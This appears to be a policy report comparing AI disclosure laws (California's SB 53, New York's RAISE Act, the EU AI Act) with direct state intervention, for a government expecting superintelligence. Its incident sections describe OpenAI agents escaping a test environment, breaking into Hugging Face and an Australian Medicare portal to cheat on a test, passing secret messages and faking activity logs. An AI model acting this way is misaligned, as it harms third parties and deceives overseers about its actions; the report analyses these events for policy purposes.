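# What a government that expects superintelligence can do: transparency requirements compared with direct intervention in AI development

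## The choice facing a government that expects superintelligence

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some of their leaders expect superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain, within a few years. A government that shares this expectation can respond in two main ways. It can set transparency requirements, which are legal duties to disclose information about models, safety practices or incidents. These leave decisions about development to the company. Or the government can intervene directly and decide whether a company may train or release a model, on what terms, and who may do such work. Most frontier developers are American, so most of the relevant laws, orders and proposals are too, but there are also European laws and plans for a US-Chinese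 agreement.

### The terms

People use the word superintelligence loosely. Common Dreams reserves it for a self-improving AI far beyond the best human minds in virtually all domains, while AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) applies it to any model that exceeds human-level intelligence. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence and other non-statutory documents, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That usage covers even an ordinary chatbot on a government website. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, as IANS's *Washington voluntary safety pact leaves tech giants to police their own superintelligence* reported. The definition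 matters because a statute that restricted "super intelligence" in the order's sense would restrict all AI.

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, including AI research, before or without public release. It is already extensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's use of coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step programming tasks) at $2,400 a day in October, at list prices. Agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve finished models.

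An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI, with each better model speeding up work on the next. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year because it depends on the supply of human researchers. They estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. This makes little difference at first because the AI share is small. Once AI and human labour are of similar size, total research effort grows at closer to the AI rate, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

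Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI could still contain them afterwards, so the incident met only the first condition and was not a loss of control. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, see it as a gross failure of security at OpenAI, not a sign of an emerging superintelligence.

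### Whether superintelligence is near

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are often made together: that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that this loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at virtually every cognitive task, and that such systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. The new evidence from late 2026 is almost entirely about the first claim.

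The most influential evidence came on 5 November from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. They estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. They guessed that AI use accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but called this very uncertain. The models could not yet make significant autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

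Forecasters reacted strongly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used METR's findings to estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes this view as an outlier even among people who fear an AI takeover, most of whom expect such risks in a few years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half, and worries that others now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

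OpenAI's own figures, published two weeks after METR's, suggest a slower pace. According to a Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of a common capability index, compared with the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the period since late 2024. That is about a sixth faster, far less than double.

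In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues against METR's reading, which he had first endorsed. He points out that METR excluded training compute as the cause but not the compute researchers spend on experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. He also distrusts the informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier agents, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. From these answers, Tadepalli calculates that the researchers are working about 1.3 times faster. His most basic objection is that superhuman AI research need not lead quickly to superhuman ability elsewhere, which METR did not study. Other fields may need data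 that AI companies cannot easily collect.

Benchmarks may also be a poor measure of research ability, because they consist largely of tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents can complete grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts built on benchmarks imply. The gap may be especially clear in mathematics, where a computer can check each step. In November an Anthropic mathematician announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. Common Dreams called the proof unverified, but a few days later Mowshowitz treated it as established in *AI #196*. A system that can help prove such a theorem could still be poor at judging which experiment is worth running on a company's computers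 for a month.

Other critics reject the concept. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence a science-fiction term in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reported that Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, does not consider current language models intelligent, because he thinks intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. It also reported that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks, is possible within five years. Alexandr Wang of Meta went further in November and wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Executives have a financial interest in such claims, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR published. Yet Wang also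 warned that people might lose control of the technology, which would be an unusual way to promote it.

Governments have changed their positions less than forecasters have. The United States and China agreed in September to open a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI incidents, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to treat AI as a national emergency. The Trump administration now uses the term "superintelligence" but opposes slowing AI development.

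The evidence indicates that AI research has accelerated at one company, though by an uncertain amount and on tasks that are easy to check. It does not show that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, but it gives officials little basis for ruling that out. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the decisive events come later.

### What the expectation changes for policy

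Regulators usually learn from accidents. After an aircraft crash, for example, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules. A catastrophe from superintelligence might leave nobody able to change the rules, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many smaller decisions made as superintelligence develops to be hard to reverse too. They also expect there to be less time for each decision. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened in a decade, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote afterwards that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

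Dangerous work may also take place before any release. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the speed-up that METR measured was based partly on models Anthropic had never released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. A law whose duties begin at release would miss the stage at which an intelligence explosion would start.

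Officials know less than companies do, as METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows. At Anthropic's invitation, METR compared the published report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could guide rivals, but he acknowledged that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress. Companies also lack some information about one another. OpenAI, which paused the training of its most capable models in September, complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep to comparable standards.

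A rule that names particular techniques or test scores may be out of date before it takes effect. Anthropic finished those three models in about four months. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy, has 120 days to write a report. AP found that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have not agreed on which core ideas should go into a law.

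The expectation of superintelligence also supports the main argument against early and forceful action. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a country that slows down alone may hand that advantage to a rival. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the task force, made this point in October, saying that no switch in Washington stops adversaries from continuing. He also wanted the government to be able to check companies' safety claims for itself.

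### The instruments, from lightest to heaviest

The instruments differ in how much of the decision passes from the company to the state.

| Instrument | What the state does |
|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Makes companies publish safety plans, test results or incidents; every decision stays with them |
| Disclosure to a regulator | Makes companies tell officials, in confidence, things they would not publish |
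| Audit | Has someone outside the company check whether its disclosures are true and its safeguards work |
| Blocking power set in law | Authorises an agency to stop the training, release or use of a model on conditions that the legislature has fixed |
| One-off executive order | Stops or restricts a particular model at the executive's own discretion, under powers that already exist |
| National project | Concentrates frontier development in one effort under the government's direction |
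| Agreement between states | Commits several governments to slow or halt development and to hold their own companies to it |

A government moves from transparency to direct intervention when it goes from auditing AI companies to being able to block them. It can easily do this without realizing it, because requiring a company to pass an audit before releasing a model gives the government the power to block the release. An executive order is a more direct intervention than a statute because the executive chooses when to act and on what terms, even though a single order may affect only one model. A government can also increase its control gradually. In soft nationalization, state control over private AI companies grows through contracts, orders and regulation, without any transfer of ownership.

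### Three yardsticks

Risk here means the probability of catastrophe with a measure in force, compared with the probability without it. A catastrophe is an event that kills very large numbers of people or permanently ends human control over the future. It could result from loss of control over AI, from people using AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure, or from war, for instance if one state attacks another because it fears the other's lead in AI. A measure can reduce one of these dangers while increasing another, so the comparison uses the total probability of catastrophe from all causes.

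Concentration of power is the degree to which a small group, whether in a company or a government, gains influence that elections, courts, markets and rivals can no longer check. Leaving every decision with developers also risks this, because whichever company reached superintelligence first might hold such influence. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the danger of a human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence, alongside that of an AI takeover. Some critics see only the human danger. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and fears the people who own the software.

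A measure is feasible if it can be both enacted and carried out. For enactment, a legislature, a president or a group of governments must adopt the measure, and it must survive in court. To carry it out, officials need staff who understand the models, knowledge of where the work is going on, and a threshold they can measure. Public opinion helps only with enactment. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought that AI had developed too fast, but inspectors can't use a poll to determine which model is too capable. OpenAI's candidate for a threshold is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, used together with other evaluations. An inspector who relied on it would need test results from inside the company.

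One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's own recommendations shows how the criteria can conflict. To prevent an extreme concentration of power in any single company or government, they would spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keep frontier AI available to many parties. But every additional developer adds another site to inspect and another competitor whose standards the others cannot see, so the measure that does most to disperse power may also make it harder to stop a dangerous training run.

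## Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

### From a vetoed bill to a disclosure law

California passed its law on frontier AI only after its governor had rejected a stricter one. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, undergo an outside audit every year, and maintain a kill switch. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the bill also included prohibitions on deployment and a dedicated regulatory board. The state would therefore have gained both information and the power to block deployment. Eight members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site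 Mission Local. OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024.

The following month Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a lighter approach in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They disagreed about SB 1047 but agreed that the public knew too little about frontier research, which companies now rarely publish. They made four proposals, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

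- A developer would announce when it first observed a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan, even in a model still under development. It would not have to explain how it achieved the capability, and a federal institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- A developer would publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- A developer would publish its safety cases, meaning its reasons for believing that its models will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. It could redact secrets, and no official would have to approve the document.
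- Employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection, starting from the final text of SB 1047.

Ball and Kokotajlo's argument was about power as well as safety. Frontier companies say that AI policy should be set democratically, but voters cannot deliberate about systems they do not know exist. Ball and Kokotajlo thought it conceivable that a company could build world-changing systems known only to its own staff and perhaps the top of the American government. They considered such an imbalance of power incompatible with a republic.

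After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who adopted the motto "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, because companies hold most of the technical expertise, and public bodies check the claims. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) set out a similar plan that July. The largest developers would publish a safety framework and a summary of the tests on each model, and certify that they follow the framework. Lying about their compliance would be illegal. Anthropic opposed fixed government standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Leading laboratories already published such documents voluntarily, so a legal duty would require little extra work, but it would stop them from withdrawing the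 disclosures as their models became more powerful.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took this approach, and he accepted further cuts to get it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed them in September. Legislators had removed independent audits that were to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost whistleblower protection. Companies could send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internal models instead of publishing them. Legislators also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

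Anthropic supported the bill, and two technology trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But he also said that the bill "does a little, not enough", in a remark quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

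SB 53 contains only part of what Ball and Kokotajlo wanted. It protects some whistleblowers and makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments. But it doesn't require them to publish the goals they train models to follow, or to tell the public about a new capability in an unreleased model. The second omission matters more to a government that expects superintelligence, because an intelligence explosion would begin inside a company.

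### What California requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish basic facts about each model and report incidents, but the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets no fine for those that fail to do so.

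A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must cover how the company defines dangerous levels of capability, reviews safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, uses outside evaluators, and deals with models that might circumvent oversight during internal use. The legislature let each company decide what its framework says on these points, but breaking the published framework is an offence. The company can lawfully change the framework, even to weaken its promises, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

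When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the unredacted report for five years.

California's rules on internal deployment are weaker. A company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. At Anthropic's recent pace of training, a single quarterly summary could cover more than one generation of models.

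The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

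A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate against them or silence them by contract. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers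 must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. An engineer who only makes models more capable is not covered and has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Only the attorney general can sue for violations, for up to $1 million each. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just qualifies as large.

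### New York's act and Europe's stronger regulator

New York copied most of California's requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The frameworks and transparency reports it requires are identical to California's, as is its definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* notes that the final act also uses annual revenue of $500 million to define a large developer.

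New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law in two main ways. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules. Large developers must help cover the office's costs and give it a statement that identifies the company and, if it is privately held, its owners, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. New York thus gets a permanent regulator that can adjust details without a new statute, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York's attorney general enforces the act, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Hochul's announcement of the law put the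 maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The amendments also removed a useful category of incident. An earlier text, summarised in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, included cases where a model acted autonomously without a user's request, if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The final text defines incidents almost exactly as California does. Four months after Hochul signed the final text, OpenAI's agents acted in a way that met the earlier definition.

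European Union law requires companies to disclose less to the public than the American laws do, but far more to the regulator. Since August 2025, the AI Act of 2024 has imposed duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the European threshold or the company learns that it will, which may be before training ends.

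The act's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model, including evaluation results and their reasons for judging the risk acceptable, but the public sees summaries at most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it still has to meet the duties in the act itself.

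The Commission gained full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers*). It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore block a model from the European market, but it can't stop an American company from training one in the United States and using it there for research. The powers are less than four months old, so it is too early to tell how readily the Commission will use the strongest of them.

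| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties |
| Safety assessment of a released model | Summary to the public | Summary to the public | Detailed report to the regulator |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
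| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to keep a model off the market | No | No | Yes |

### OpenAI's incidents under the California law

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of SB 53. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with reduced guardrails, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents found a way onto the internet and used stolen credentials and an unknown vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI said they were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR reported that the agents left one another secret messages and faked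 parts of their activity logs.

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has stressed that the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*.

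SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and nobody reported any. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which seems to require more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage under the act's definition of such a risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

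At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Most companies would probably read the act the same way, but the provision on deception could support another reading. The agents faked activity logs, which is a way of deceiving the developer. They did so during an evaluation, but it was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" may not apply. METR published its account of the faked logs in late August, after Snow testified. Officials would still have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, a phrase the act doesn't define. The office has kept to a narrow reading. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

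If the attack had been reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, its report to California's Office of Emergency Services would have been due on 4 August. Only the office would have received that report. The office's first public account would have been its annual report, due from January 2027, which must be anonymised and aggregated, but both companies disclosed the attack themselves in July. New York's deadline would have been 23 July if its act had been in force. The European code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have meant 25 July. It is unclear whether that duty applied, because European duties depend on a model being on the European market and one of the two models had not been released.

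An earlier warning would have been more useful. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. A quarterly summary to the state might have mentioned it, but only if OpenAI had treated it as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk. OpenAI later let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. The public therefore knows a good deal about what the agents did, but much less about what OpenAI knew in May and June.

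The second case took longer to come out. OpenAI's agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, and OpenAI told the Australian government in September. SB 53 required a report only if the intrusion caused injury or damage on the scale the act requires, or if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. The deadline for any required report would have depended on when OpenAI discovered the intrusion. If it did so on 30 June, the report would have been due by 15 July, but if it did so in September, a report that month could have been on time. The rule therefore gives companies that monitor their agents poorly more time to report. Whatever the deadline, the report would have gone to officials in California, and the act contains no general duty to tell the victim.

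Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover other intrusions either, so officials could not learn of them through the act. In September Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Anthropic and Meta have reported that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

In August OpenAI asked California to fill part of the gap by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A duty to monitor would also make it harder for developers to excuse discovering such conduct late.

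Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which sponsored SB 53, says California could by now have been setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to prevent such losses of control. Both supported the stricter approach, but neither can show that an annual audit would have found the flaw the agents used. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation. Their stronger argument in 2024, that the danger was hypothetical, no longer holds.

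### Whether companies comply

Voluntary disclosure had a poor record before these laws. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public models, but in 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information on safety tests. OpenAI published no system card, the usual document on a model's tests and risks, for GPT-4.1. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that Google may not have technically broken its promise, which set no deadline. But for weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

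Systematic studies found similar gaps. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept those promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half, and the average for the security of model weights was 17%. A low score can mean that a company broke its promises or that it kept them without publishing evidence.

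The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates companies on 100 indicators, from training data to the effects of their models on users. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Scores rose in 2024 after the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, which suggests that public scoring can lead companies to disclose more. The later fall is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators and the set of companies. Because the index measures only what companies reveal, a company could score well while running a dangerous training programme.

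There is little evidence yet on whether legal duties work better. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can tell whether a company has published a framework much more easily than they can tell whether the company follows it.

The main enforcement so far has relied on older laws. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about wider cybersecurity risks (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and counts the attack as one of 80 known incidents (CBS News,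 *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Neither claim rests on SB 53's reporting duties. The suit seeks $2,500 per violation, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53 (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026).

Bonta's suit against OpenAI shows how disclosure can help a prosecutor, who can compare a company's public assurances with its conduct. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping while it assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent about the incident and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. If companies conclude that candour mainly attracts lawsuits, they will volunteer less, and the state will depend more on the disclosures it can compel.

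### What disclosure can achieve

Disclosure laws are the easiest of these policies to enact. California's Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 at an earlier stage, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, though Illinois added outside audits. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that a narrow law also leaves companies free to experiment with safeguards and lets the state write rules for demonstrated risks. If superintelligence turns out to be decades away, a disclosure law will have done little harm, because it will only have made a few rich companies publish documents that most of them were already publishing.

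Officials also learn enough from disclosure to write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) warns that a government may lock in bad policy by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting, and it presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Some contributors have an interest in how the law develops. One has since joined Anthropic, another works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and Ball, who advised on the study, is now at OpenAI. Still, the paper acknowledges that California needs better incident reports and more capacity to evaluate models, and that it must prepare for AI that automates AI research.

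California soon followed SB 53 with recommendations, published on 18 November 2026, for safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers and state powers in an emergency (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). SB 53 may have prepared officials for this step. But the most important evidence of the year, about the Hugging Face attack, reached the public because the companies disclosed it, not through the law's reporting system.

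One objection is that the documents are too vague to be useful. Stanford Law School calls what SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions", and Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Even published test results can be unclear to experts. After OpenAI released its biological-risk tests for the model o1-preview, one independent analyst could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk. SB 53 may make the vagueness worse, because a company that is liable for breaking its framework has a reason to promise little. Defenders can reply that false statements are now illegal and that even a vague framework is public, so critics can compare it with a rival's. Both replies are sound, but these checks work slowly, and a false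 statement has to come to light before anyone can sue over it.

The objection about internal deployment is more serious for a government that expects superintelligence. Under Ball and Kokotajlo's first proposal, the public would have learned of a dangerous capability as soon as a company observed it. Under SB 53, the company's framework must address internal use and the state receives summaries, but the public may hear nothing about a particular model until its release. If a company kept its best model for its own research, the public might never hear about it. Publishing more would also carry risks. News of a breakthrough could lead rivals to speed up, and details could help thieves or foreign governments. Ball and Kokotajlo tried to limit these risks by disclosing only that a capability exists, though competitors would still learn what is possible.

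The laws do less about power gained in secret than early supporters of transparency requirements hoped. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk concerns mass casualties and property damage, so it would not cover a company that used an unreleased model to gain political influence. The definition also excludes lawful federal activity, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Confidential reports help officials but do not inform the public. The European system has the same weakness, since its most detailed reports go to the Commission. Whistleblowers are the best safeguard against such secrecy, but they are protected mainly when they report catastrophic risks or violations of law.

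The California and New York laws also give officials no way to act on what they learn. If a company truthfully reported that it was training a model it might not be able to control, and its framework allowed this, neither state could use its disclosure law to stop the training. Supporters answer that legislators can add powers once they have evidence, and that public pressure may work sooner. Ajeya Cotra, a specialist in AI risk, told Transformer that if high-risk AI arrived within a few years, companies would probably break their own safety policies, at least in spirit, because they would not have time to prepare safeguards. Legislatures would also be short of time. In September Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked frontier developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification, because AI would probably advance faster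 than governments could act.

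## Does disclosure make a race safer? What the models show

A developer's rivals can read whatever it publishes. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, to study how this affects a race to build a dangerous technology. Their best-known finding is that a race can become more dangerous when competitors know how close they are to one another. But this finding depends on assumptions that only partly fit AI companies, and it concerns disclosure of capabilities, whereas the laws in California and New York deal mostly with safety practices.

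### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first AI, which it assumes will transform the world. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. A disaster is equally bad for every team.

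A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" toward its rivals. If e is 0, the team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. When the leader works at safety s, the runner-up has two options:

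- It can let the leader win. The leader avoids disaster with probability s, and its success is worth 1 − e to the runner-up, so this option is worth (1 − e)s.
- It can overtake. To make up the gap, it must cut its own safety to just under s − D. Its own success is worth 1, so this option is worth about s − D.

Overtaking is worthwhile if s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore keep its lead with safety of at most D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula.

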